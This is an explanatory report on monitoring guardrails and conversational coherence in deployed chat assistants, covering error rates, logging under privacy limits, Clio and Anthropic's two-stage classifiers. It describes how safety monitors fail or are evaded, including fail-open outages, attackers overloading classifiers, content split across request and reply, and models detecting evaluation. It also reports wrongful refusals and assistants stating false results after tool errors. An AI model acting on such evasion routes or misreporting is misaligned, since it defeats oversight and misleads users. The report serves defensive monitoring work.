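# Monitoring guardrails and conversational coherence in deployed AI systems

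## What is monitored, and why testing before release is not enough

Companies that offer a language model to the public, as a customer-service assistant or a general chatbot, monitor it after launch by recording part of what passes through the live system and checking it for faults. In a chat system, they mainly monitor guardrails and coherence. Guardrails are the parts of the system meant to stop unwanted requests or answers, whether developers trained them into the model or added them around it. For example, a guardrail might make a bank's assistant decline to read out another customer's balance. A conversation is coherent when its replies fit what came before, without contradiction, forgetting or irrelevance. It is incoherent if, for example, a user mentions that she is vegetarian and the assistant recommends a steakhouse four messages later.

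Ordinary software monitoring misses most failures of both kinds. Engineers who run web services track error rates, response times and whether the service answers at all. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of unnoticed measurement failures in AI systems, points out that these figures record whether a response arrived but don't measure its quality. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that serves language models, also observes that a timely reply with HTTP 200, the web's standard success code, counts as a success whatever it contains. The resulting failures are usually called silent failures, which *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) defines as those whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. *Evaluation Blindness* classes 53% of the public incidents it could verify as silent. The true share is probably higher, since a list of public incidents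 cannot include failures that nobody noticed.

### One message through the system

A traveller might write to an airline's chat assistant: "My daughter has a fever. Can I move tomorrow's flight, and how much paracetamol can she have before we board?"

Before sending this text to the model, the application adds a system prompt containing the operator's standing instructions ("help customers of this airline with their bookings"). It also adds the conversation so far, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. If the application drops or scrambles part of that history, the model produces a fluent reply to a conversation that differs from the real one. *FailureAtlas* lists two faults of this kind, a clash between simultaneous requests and a mix-up of index numbers in streamed replies. Both corrupt the system's internal state while the system reports that it is working normally.

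The next stage is the input check, where operators commonly use a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that scores a request or an answer and can trigger a block. *Persona Guardrail*, a 2026 paper by Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber, describes a classifier that outputs a single token, allow or block, with a target of under 100 milliseconds for nine calls in ten. An input check can fail through configuration alone. Microsoft lets customers attach one guardrail to a model and another to an agent, a system that uses the model to operate tools such as a booking database. The agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's. If an operator sets the model's guardrail to scan for violent content but gives the agent one that covers only user input and final output, everything that passes between the agent and its tools goes unscanned, and no error appears.

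The message then reaches the model, which has its own guardrails in the form of trained refusals. In its documentation for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treats this safety training separately from the protections in the surrounding product. An operator who sees a live refusal often can't tell which layer produced it. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained that an assistant refused to book medical appointments although he had set the filters for violence and self-harm to block as little as possible. Yoshioka (2025) had switched off every filter and still got a refusal for one spelling of a Japanese sweet's name but not for another. These support forum posts show that the problem occurs but give little evidence of how often.

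The model can also hide a fault in another part of the system. Suppose the booking database returns an error and the model replies that the flight is now on Thursday. The reply is false, but it would pass any test of coherence. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* calls this fail-plausible failure, in which the system turns an error into false output that is coherent and fits the context.

An output check should score the answer before the traveller gets it. But in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, the answer still goes out if the filter is down or too slow. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the request completes unfiltered with HTTP 200, and the only trace is an error entry in a results field that the customer's own software has to check. Microsoft also offers an asynchronous mode that sends text to the user immediately while the filter runs, so a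 user may read a passage before the filter has finished checking it.

The system returns a reply, a refusal or a fallback, in which it sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and passes many of the flagged ones to its Opus models. A fallback fails silently when the user doesn't know that a different model answered. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* records that when the company began rerouting flagged requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, it first notified users in a test version of one client, with notices in the others to follow within days. Some of Fable 5's safeguards were at first invisible by design. frb's *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* relays a statement from Anthropic's developer account that invisible safeguards can have a narrower target and so allowed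 a quick launch with few false alarms. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which model had answered them.

### Right and wrong flags

A guardrail either flags a message or lets it pass, and the message either breaks the operator's policy or doesn't. That gives four outcomes.

| | Message breaks the policy | Message is legitimate |
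|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive (TP): a correct block | False positive (FP): a wrongful block |
| **Not flagged** | False negative (FN): a miss | True negative (TN): a correct pass |

A hotel guest who asks how to kill bedbugs and gets a refusal has run into a false positive. If a stranger claims to be a guest's husband and the hotel's assistant gives him her room number, that is a false negative. Each error has its own rate, with its own denominator:

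- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate messages that the guardrail flags;
- false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of policy-breaking messages that it misses.

The flag rate, the share of all messages that the guardrail flags, does not show how many harmful messages it misses or how many innocent ones it flags. Suppose 200 messages in 10,000 break the policy and the guardrail flags 200. The flag rate is 2% whether it flags exactly those messages or flags 200 innocent ones and misses every harmful one. Pal and colleagues log allow and block rates for each of Uber's assistants, but warn that these rates point to examples worth investigating and do not estimate errors. To estimate an error rate, someone has to determine the correct decision for each message in a sample.

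### Did it run, was it correct, was the policy right?

These questions are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

Logs show whether the guardrail ran, if someone reads the right field. In *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, Klymok (2025) describes creating a filter, applying it, trying to trigger every category and getting ordinary replies each time. That filter would look flawless on a chart of false positives, because a guardrail that never blocks anything can't block anyone wrongly. Some traffic may also never reach the classifier. Uber's system rejects prompts above a length limit before the classifier processes them. Pal and colleagues report that these prompts make up 2.1% of production traffic (the requests and conversations of real users) and that the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions in live use. The second figure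 can't count the long prompts as blocks unless at least half of them break the policy.

The error table classifies the guardrail's decisions as correct or wrong, which requires a policy to judge them against. In the traveller's message, moving the flight is part of the assistant's job and the paracetamol is not, so whether the guardrail should let the message through depends on the policy. Pal and colleagues built a test set with 180 such mixed messages, each combining a legitimate request with an off-topic or hostile one. Their guardrail blocked 92.2% of them, about 166. It also wrongly blocked about 36 of the 1,004 purely legitimate messages, or 3.6%. If the policy is to block mixed messages, the 166 blocks are correct and the false-positive rate stays at 3.6%. If the policy is to let them through, the same decisions amount to about 202 wrongful blocks in 1,184 legitimate messages, a rate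 of 17.1%.

Which figure is right depends on what the airline wants its assistant to do with a worried parent, and more labelling would not settle that. Uber's system therefore lets each assistant's owner decide whether to reject harmless off-topic questions. An operator with a sound policy can still choose the wrong setting. Microsoft's settings table describes the level that flags content of low severity and above as the least restrictive, and the level that flags only the most severe content as the most restrictive. These descriptions look swapped, and an operator who relied on them would get the reverse of the intended policy even if the classifier worked perfectly.

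### Where tests before release fall short

Developers test guardrails and conversations before launch. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call these tests valuable but inherently limited, because they take place mostly in controlled settings.

Real users' messages differ from test prompts. When Pal and colleagues compared candidate classifiers for Uber, one of them, Qwen3-8B, let through 92% of the most frequent legitimate queries but only 85% of a broader collection. A team that had tested it only on the common queries would have expected it to wrongly block 8% of legitimate queries and seen closer to 15%. A benchmark can also overstate errors. On the team's benchmark, the guardrail's best configuration wrongly passed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked, while the reported live figure was below 2%. The benchmark is deliberately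 hard (288 of its messages are requests that suit one assistant but are sent to another), and live traffic presumably contains more easy cases. Both figures come from the company that built the system. Still, using the benchmark figure to predict live performance would have overestimated the error rate by a factor of two or more.

Outputs also vary between runs. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts repeatedly with five random seeds and checked whether the models' decision to refuse stayed the same. On average, the decision changed for 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0, the least random setting, and for 19.4% at temperature 1. Across all temperatures, a single run matched the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time, and the study recommends at least three samples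 per prompt. It tested small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and leaves open whether larger ones are more consistent, so the percentages may not apply to the large commercial systems of 2026. Repeated sampling still makes sense for any system that picks its words partly at random.

The system also changes after launch. Anthropic continues to adjust the classifiers on its Opus 5 models to reduce false positives, so a test result from launch week may no longer apply. Testing the model without its classifiers doesn't solve this. The Batch notes that for Fable 5, a score obtained that way measures a system the public can't use. Operators who build on another company's model may get no warning of a change. *GPT 5.4 in the deployment always responded with "I'm sorry* (He, 2026) describes an application that worked until one day it refused even the word "hi", although its code and system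 prompt hadn't changed.

Such a change is called drift if it lasts. Drift can occur in the traffic, in the system's behaviour, or in the instrument that measures it, and it can happen without any fault. For example, a supermarket adds a pharmacy counter, and from then on a tenth of the questions to its assistant are about medicines, which nobody had in mind when writing the tests.

Some models, finally, can detect that they are under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

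*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of failures in a live agent system that had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These prevented none of the new kinds of incident, though they stopped 87% from happening again. The best detector was a person reading the output. This is only one system, and its own engineers appear to have written the record, but the pattern is what one would expect when people write tests after a failure has shown them what to test for.

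### The NIST survey of monitoring

The broadest account of the field so far is a report by Rao and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It comes mainly from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which held three workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 people from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the total given in the report's appendix is more than 250. In parallel, the team reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and ending with 87, none later than June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team coded excerpts from the papers into the same six categories of monitoring.

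The report assigns neither guardrails nor coherence to a category by name. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of its definitions.

| Category | NIST's question | What belongs there in a chat system |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correctness of guardrail decisions; coherence; drift in either |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Whether the guardrail ran, and how quickly |
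| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Coherence as users experience it; wrongful refusals; notice of a fallback |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | False negatives under deliberate attack |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the policy matches the law and the acceptable-use rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Little that single conversations can show |

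NIST's authors concede that the categories overlap, and guardrails fall into at least four of them.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". Workshop participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale and reported a shortage of trustworthy labelled data to check live outputs against. They also wanted baselines, and thresholds for deciding when a deviation calls for action. One participant remarked that many organisations do not monitor for policy violations at all. These findings come from notes of what practitioners said in the spring of 2025 and don't measure how well any company monitors. Uber's account of October 2026 describes a detailed routine of labelling and review, but the description comes from the people who built the routine and doesn't validate it as a method. NIST's *New Report*, the summary issued with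 the survey, calls AI monitoring "a vast and fragmented space".

Researchers may have neglected coherence more than guardrails. Coherence falls partly under human factors, a category that made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Rao and colleagues say this difference may be a sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

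## Recording live conversations within privacy limits

An operator needs a record of what happened at a given turn to find out why a guardrail blocked a message or why an assistant contradicted itself. Most of that record is identifiers, version numbers and verdicts. Answering some questions also requires the text of the conversation, which users, privacy law and business customers restrict.

### A record of one turn

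Suppose the airline's assistant answered both of the traveller's questions, about moving her flight and about paracetamol for her daughter. The next day she complains that it told her the adult dose. The table shows an invented record of that turn and, for each field, a question that staff couldn't answer without it.

| Field | Invented entry | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and turn | Conversation 4471, turn 3 | Had she already given the child's age? |
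| Time | 5 October 2026, 18:42 | Was this before or after that evening's update? |
| Model version | Release of 28 September | Had the supplier changed the model? |
| System prompt version | 31 | Had the airline told the assistant to avoid medical advice? |
| Policy version | 12 | Did the rules that day allow medical questions? |
| Classifier version | 2.4 | Did the same classifier score last week's messages? |
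| Input check | Score 0.62, limit 0.70, allowed | Would a stricter limit have stopped the message? |
| Output check | No score, timed out | Did anything check the answer before she got it? |
| Latency | Input check 48 ms, output check 300 ms, whole turn 2.9 s | Are the checks slowing down and likely to time out more often? |
| Fallback | None | Which model wrote the answer? |
| Final outcome | Answer delivered in full | What did she receive? |

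The output check timed out and the application sent the answer anyway, so no classifier scored the dose. If the software logged every unblocked answer as "allowed", staff could spend hours looking for an error in a classifier that never processed the text.

A version number helps only if the text it refers to stays fixed. At Uber, each assistant's policy consists of four lists, which set out the allowed and blocked intents for user messages and for replies. According to Pal and colleagues, the system copies these lists into a snapshot that later edits don't change, so a version number still refers to the same lists a year later. Uber also maintains a central list of attack patterns that every assistant's guardrail uses. If the version number doesn't cover that list, adding a pattern could increase blocks across all assistants even though no policy version changed.

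Several programs produce these fields, and each may write its own log. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. One remedy is to give each message an identifier that every program records in its log. If the fallback service omits the identifier, reviewers can't use it to match the flagged request in one log to the answer in another.

### Uber's log, and what coherence needs in addition

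For every interaction, Uber's guardrail logs its decision, the assistant's identifier, the boundary it checked, the policy version, the time the classifier took and the final outcome. An operator can use these fields to chart block rates by assistant and notice, for example, if they doubled after a policy change. Pal and colleagues don't list a score among the fields, and without one, an operator couldn't work out how many more messages a stricter setting would have blocked.

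Uber's routine metrics contain identifiers and aggregate figures but no raw prompts, responses or intent lists, probably because the metrics don't require them. Block rates can be charted without the prompts, and more people see the charts than should read customers' messages. The policy version already identifies the intent lists. When Uber does keep text for debugging or refining a policy, it keeps only a sample, which it redacts or trims, restricts access to and deletes after a set period. Reviewers can judge whether a decision was right only from this sample, because the complete log contains no text.

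Pal and colleagues do not list a conversation identifier among the logged fields, though the metrics may contain one. Their guardrail checks one message or reply at a time, and they leave checks that include earlier turns for future work. Many guardrail decisions don't require those turns. For example, a request for another customer's bookings breaks the policy whatever came before it.

Coherence is different because a reply can look good on its own and still conflict with an earlier message, as the steakhouse recommendation to the vegetarian user does. A log of single requests might hold both the recommendation and her message about her diet, among thousands of others, with nothing to connect them. The operator therefore has to store the turns in order under one conversation identifier. It should also record which earlier turns the application sent to the model, so that staff can tell whether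 the application left out her message or the model received it and failed to use it. A list of turn numbers is enough, so the operator doesn't need to store the text twice.

Linked turns reveal more about a person than separate messages do. A message about a child's fever identifies almost nobody, but thirty linked messages that also mention a home airport and a custody hearing may identify one family. Removing names doesn't solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning from research on AI agents that timestamps and activity details could help a third party identify users even when the identifier itself reveals nothing.

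### Limits on keeping and reading text

In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer chatbot whether it could train models on their conversations. According to the Czech news report *Claude nově chce využívat data z chatů k trénování AI* (Lupa.cz), the company would keep conversations for five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused. Users' choice about training therefore also determined how long any record of a fault in their conversations would be kept.

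Business customers often negotiate stricter terms. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to enterprise customers may also prevent sharing. Some contracts provide for zero retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or responses. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data for its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days to help detect new kinds of cyberattack, and customers objected to this move away from zero retention.

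Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes a compromise that Anthropic offered in November. Customers still have to retain the data for 30 days, but they can do so on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored text for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the transcript. Anthropic receives an alert too but can't access the related data, so it would depend on the customer to learn whether the alarm was false. Metz also reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its model processes them.

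### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio, a tool that Anthropic built for its own chat service, turns large numbers of conversations into descriptions of groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works. If the traveller's conversation went through it, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A small model processes the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions are to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns and to use at most two sentences. The result might be "The user asked to rebook a flight and asked about medicine for a sick child."
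2. Another model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts them into groups.
3. Clio discards groups that come from too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model receives 50 summaries from a group and 50 that lie just outside it. It writes a title and a short description that fit the first set and not the second, perhaps "Rebook travel because of family illness".
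5. A further model check removes any group whose description contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, which analysts can browse.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations. To test the privacy protections, they had a model rate text from 5,000 conversations for information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. It found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the result still depends on one model detecting identifying information that other models failed to remove.

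In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an outsider could extract the medical history from up to 65% of targeted synthetic chats. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and reported in August 2026 that outside auditors could not re-identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they describe. This matters more now that Anthropic has let three outside research institutions run studies through the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Differential privacy is an alternative that mathematically limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. *Urania* (2025) applies it to conversation summaries, though Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were hard to combine with rich text descriptions.

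In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when Clio is used for research. For safety work, the company uses a different version that omits steps 3 and 5 and can link results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff can then read conversations flagged as violations. People also had to read 200 conversations to check whether Clio's summaries were accurate.

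Tamkin and colleagues judged 96% of Clio's conversation summaries accurate. The main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests when a long conversation covered several topics. But even an accurate summary omits the details needed to check a complaint. The summary "asked about medicine for a sick child" doesn't show whether the assistant gave the adult dose or contradicted itself six turns later. Rare faults can also disappear. If eight passengers a week get the wrong dose, Clio may discard their conversations as too small a group or merge them into a larger one about travel and illness. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

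Clio works better for errors that a guardrail makes repeatedly. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate each one from 1 to 5 for potential harm, then compared the average rating in each group of similar conversations with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they diverged, the classifiers had often flagged harmless résumé advice and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit content. The comparison assumes that the model's ratings are correct, so it can identify likely errors but can't measure error rates.

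### Who is missing from the sample

The results in *Clio* cover only individual users on the free and Pro plans. They exclude business customers, so they can't show whether the classifiers wrongly flag business documents such as an insurer's claims letters.

Opt-outs distort a sample if the people who opt out have different conversations from those who stay. Suppose an airline's assistant handles 10,000 conversations, of which 2,000 involve medical needs. It wrongly refuses 10% of the medical ones and 2% of the rest, 360 in all, so the true rate is 3.6%. Now suppose 60% of the medical users opt out of storage, but only 10% of the others do. The airline keeps 800 medical conversations with 80 wrongful refusals and 7,200 others with 144, so it measures a rate of 2.8% (224 in 8,000). A larger sample with the same opt-out rates would reduce the random error but not this bias.

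If the airline is allowed to count the topics of all its conversations, it can correct for the opt-outs by weighting medical conversations at their true share of 20%, which brings the estimate back to 3.6%. But this assumes that medical users who opted out were refused as often as those who stayed. If those who opted out asked about more delicate matters and were refused 15% of the time, the true overall rate is 4.2%, while the corrected estimate is still 3.6%.

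Retention rules can skew a store of conversations even if nobody opts out. Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek report that relays TechCrunch, describes the company's earlier rule for consumers. The company deleted ordinary conversations within 30 days but could keep those it had flagged as policy violations for up to two years. Suppose a service with that rule handles 10,000 conversations a month and flags 1% of them. After two years it holds about 9,900 unflagged conversations and up to 2,400 flagged ones, so flagged conversations could make up almost 20% of the store. The service also deletes policy-breaking conversations that the guardrail didn't flag, so it can't examine one if a complaint arrives on day 40.

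Anthropic has sometimes sampled single replies and then retrieved the conversations they came from, which gives long conversations more weight. If 90 conversations contain two replies each and 10 contain 20 each, a randomly chosen reply is more likely to come from one of the 10 long conversations. To estimate the share of faulty conversations, an operator has to sample conversations directly or correct for their length.

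### Measuring without keeping text

An operator that isn't allowed to store conversation text can still store every field in the invented example record, provided its contracts allow the identifiers. It can use these fields to calculate flag rates, timeouts, fallbacks and conversation length. It can also run a new guardrail in shadow deployment, which records the guardrail's verdicts on live traffic without acting on them, and count how often they differ from the old guardrail's. Without the text, though, it can't check which guardrail was right when they disagree.

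An operator can make some judgements about content before it deletes the text. An AI judge, a language model that labels conversations against written criteria, could score each conversation for coherence when it ends, and the operator could store only the score. But if the operator discovers in March that the judge marks ordinary Spanish replies as incoherent, it can't rescore January's conversations because the text is gone. It also can't apply a revised policy to them, replay them against a new model or search them again for a rare fault.

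Measuring a guardrail's error rates requires a labelled sample of conversations. The operator can ask users to volunteer theirs, but volunteers may differ from other users in the same way that people who don't opt out may differ from those who do. A business customer's staff could label a random sample of 300 conversations on their own systems and send the operator only the counts of correct blocks, wrongful blocks, misses and correct passes.

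## Measuring whether guardrails block the right requests

Six rates cover most of what an operator can learn about its guardrails from the logs alone, and each has its own denominator.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Requests on which a guardrail fires | All requests it checks |
| Refusal rate | Requests that the guardrail or the model declines to answer | All requests |
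| Fallback rate | Requests that go to a less capable model after a flag | All requests |
| Escalation rate | Requests that a cheap first check passes to a better one | All requests that the first check scores |
| Timeout rate | Requests for which a check returns no verdict in time | All requests sent to that check |
| Appeal rate | Refusals and fallbacks that users dispute | All refusals and fallbacks that follow a flag |

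Suppose the airline's assistant receives 100,000 requests in a day. A lightweight first check passes 5,000 of them to a better classifier, so the escalation rate is 5%. The first check times out on 200 (0.2%). The guardrail flags 400 (0.4%), sends 300 of these to a less capable model (a fallback rate of 0.3%) and refuses the other 100. The model itself declines a further 900, which brings the refusal rate to 1%. Users dispute 12 of the 400 flags, an appeal rate of 3%.

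The flag rate and the other five figures don't measure errors, because none of them depends on whether a decision was right. Even the 12 appeals are not a reliable count of wrong refusals, since a passenger whose question was wrongly refused may phone the airline instead, and one whose question was rightly refused may still appeal.

The guardrail flagged 400 requests, so if at least 99,000 of the day's requests were legitimate, its false-positive rate is at most about 0.4%. The counts don't put a comparable limit on misses, because the 99,600 unflagged requests might include five harmful ones or 500.

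The same flag can also count towards different rates depending on the product. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic's chat apps by default send a flagged request to an Opus model, which counts as a fallback. Customers who connect their own software to the model through the API have to set up fallbacks themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns HTTP 200 and a field that gives the reason the model stopped. A customer who treats every 200 as an answer will miss these refusals.

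After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. If the classifier flags only the third of 20 messages, it has flagged 5% of the requests, but Opus writes 18 of the 20 replies, or 90%. A user who switches back may trigger the classifier again because the original message is still part of the conversation, so one sentence can produce several flags. The classifier also checks files and search results that the model reads, so the user may not have written the flagged sentence.

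### How small rates add up

Suppose a system has five guards, each of which wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent. A legitimate request's chance of passing all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%. Together the guards wrongly flag about 4.9% of legitimate requests, although the team responsible for each guard can truthfully report a rate of 1%.

Independence is an assumption, and the combined rate could be anywhere from 1%, if all five guards make their mistakes on the same requests, to 5%, if no two ever do. An operator can find out which case is closer by logging every guard's verdict on every request, including those an earlier guard already blocked.

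Overlap between guards also affects how many harmful requests get through. If each of the five guards misses 40% of some kind of harmful request and their misses are independent, only about 1% of those requests get past all five. If they all miss the same requests, 40% still get through, and four of the guards are redundant for that kind of request.

If a guard flags 0.5% of requests at random, about 4.9% of ten-request sessions contain at least one flag. A company could describe this guard as affecting one request in 200 or about one session in 20. Real flags cluster in certain conversations, so converting one figure into the other requires knowing how long sessions are and how flags are distributed among them.

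### Catching a guardrail that has stopped working

A broken guardrail produces no flags, but a working one can also go a day without any. If a guardrail normally flags 0.05% of requests and an assistant receives 2,000 requests a day, it will flag one a day on average, and more than a third of days will have no flags. An operator watching only the flag rate might need a week to suspect an outage.

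In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They report that infrastructure bugs found during development and testing had the same effect as a successful attack. They conclude that companies need to test the whole path from request to reply, because even a perfect classifier is useless if the software around it is misconfigured.

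Engineers can check a guardrail by sending known test requests through the live system. A bank might ask its own assistant for another customer's balance, which the guardrail must block, and for the branch's opening hours, which it must allow. Both kinds are necessary, since a guardrail that blocks everything would pass a test made only of forbidden requests. The tests have to enter where customers' messages do, because sending them directly to the classifier would show whether it works but not whether the application calls it. Engineers also need to keep the tests out of the ordinary statistics, preferably with a marker that only the logging software can read.

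Operators need more tests to detect a fault that affects less of the system. Suppose 2% of the servers still run an old configuration without the output check, and the system assigns requests to servers at random. Each test has a 2% chance of reaching one of those servers, so an operator needs 149 tests for a 95% chance of reaching at least one (0.98^149 is just under 0.05). At one test every ten minutes, that takes about 25 hours. Even if every test passes, the results don't provide an error rate for real traffic, because operators choose test requests with obvious answers.

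Operators can also look for unchecked requests by comparing the number of requests received with the number of classifier verdicts. Suppose the airline's application received 100,000 requests but the input classifier returned only 97,700 verdicts. If the application rejected 2,000 requests for length and 200 timed out, 100 remain unexplained. A new feature in the mobile app may be sending its requests by a route that skips the check. An overall figure of 97.7% checked would not reveal this, so operators learn more by comparing the counts separately for each app, language and software version.

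The requests for which an automated judge returns no verdict can cluster by subject. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system and had a model judge whether each attempt had succeeded. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the judging model refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall but 10% of those for one of the eight questions. Anthropic estimated that a better grading run would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. The effect was small here, but a safety classifier that skips requests on one dangerous topic would fail to check the requests the operator most needs checked.

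When a classifier is down or too slow, the system can fail open, which lets requests through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks them. Azure OpenAI fails open, as described earlier. Suppose an outage affects 20,000 requests, of which 20 break the policy. Failing open lets those 20 reach the model, while failing closed blocks 19,980 legitimate ones. For questions about baggage allowances, most operators would probably prefer to fail open. For a system that could help someone build a weapon, letting those 20 through may be far worse than annoying thousands of users. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to overload the classifier.

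An operator can make different choices for different kinds of request. The airline could let general questions through during an outage but block refunds and changes to passenger details. It could also send all traffic to a less capable model until the classifier recovers. Either way, it should log these requests as unchecked. Otherwise an outage looks like a surge in harmful requests under a fail-closed rule and a drop under a fail-open rule.

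### How Anthropic's two-stage classifiers work

Shadow deployment lets an operator find out how often a new guardrail would fire before it affects users. Anthropic used it for the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which succeeds Constitutional Classifiers. The earlier system is named after its "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and what isn't. Anthropic used a model to generate examples from these rules and trained classifiers on the examples.

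The earlier system checked requests and replies separately. Testers found that they could disguise harmful content from a classifier that saw only one side of the exchange. The new system therefore scores each reply together with the request that led to it, and does so while the model is still writing. It works in two stages:

1. A linear probe monitors every exchange. As the protected model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The system averages the score over neighbouring words, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger a flag.
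2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores and compares the result with a second threshold.

The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These scores are logits, which convert to a probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Suppose a chemistry student's question gets a probe score of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, but the classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, a probability of 33%. The student gets an answer if the threshold is above 33%.

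The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For a typical open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The two stages also make fairly different mistakes. On a set of attack attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe and classifier caught more attacks than either did alone.

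In the two-stage design, the better classifier never checks a harmful exchange if the probe gives it a low score. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the better classifier flags 95% of those, the system catches only about 90% of harmful exchanges. The operator can lower the probe's threshold to escalate more, but this takes more compute.

### What the shadow deployment measured

Anthropic ran the new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them, so the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. Mistaking the escalation rate for the refusal rate would overstate the effect on users about a hundredfold.

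Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three predecessors. The attack figures come from paid testers. An attack counts as a high-risk bypass if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk bypasses per 1,000 attack queries | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 0.073% |
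| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 27.8 | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs much less to run. It refuses roughly a third more live requests than the two intermediate systems, which the comparison with the last generation can obscure. Its advantage against attackers is also less certain than the table suggests, because testers found only one bypass in 198,000 queries. If the final system were exactly as weak as the last generation, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats every query as an independent attempt, which overstates the evidence for the final system. Anthropic also changed the prize rules and half of the questions between campaigns.

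The live refusal rates show why testing on a public dataset can't replace shadow deployment. Anthropic had set both the last-generation system and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On live traffic, the last-generation system refused 0.073%, almost twice the classifier's 0.038%, though the two may not have run on the same traffic.

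It is unclear which period the 0.05% refusal rate covers. The paper's main text links it to the month of shadow deployment, but an appendix dates the refusal rates to the first week after deployment. December traffic may also include fewer questions from students and laboratories than October traffic. The probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did, so the system might refuse more requests during term time.

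Shadow deployment can't show how users respond to a block, since nobody experiences one. A blocked user might rephrase the question or give up, which would change the rest of the conversation. Shadow deployment also can't count misses, because harmful requests that neither stage flags look the same in the log as harmless ones.

### Is 0.05% an improvement on 0.38%?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the two rates are not comparable.

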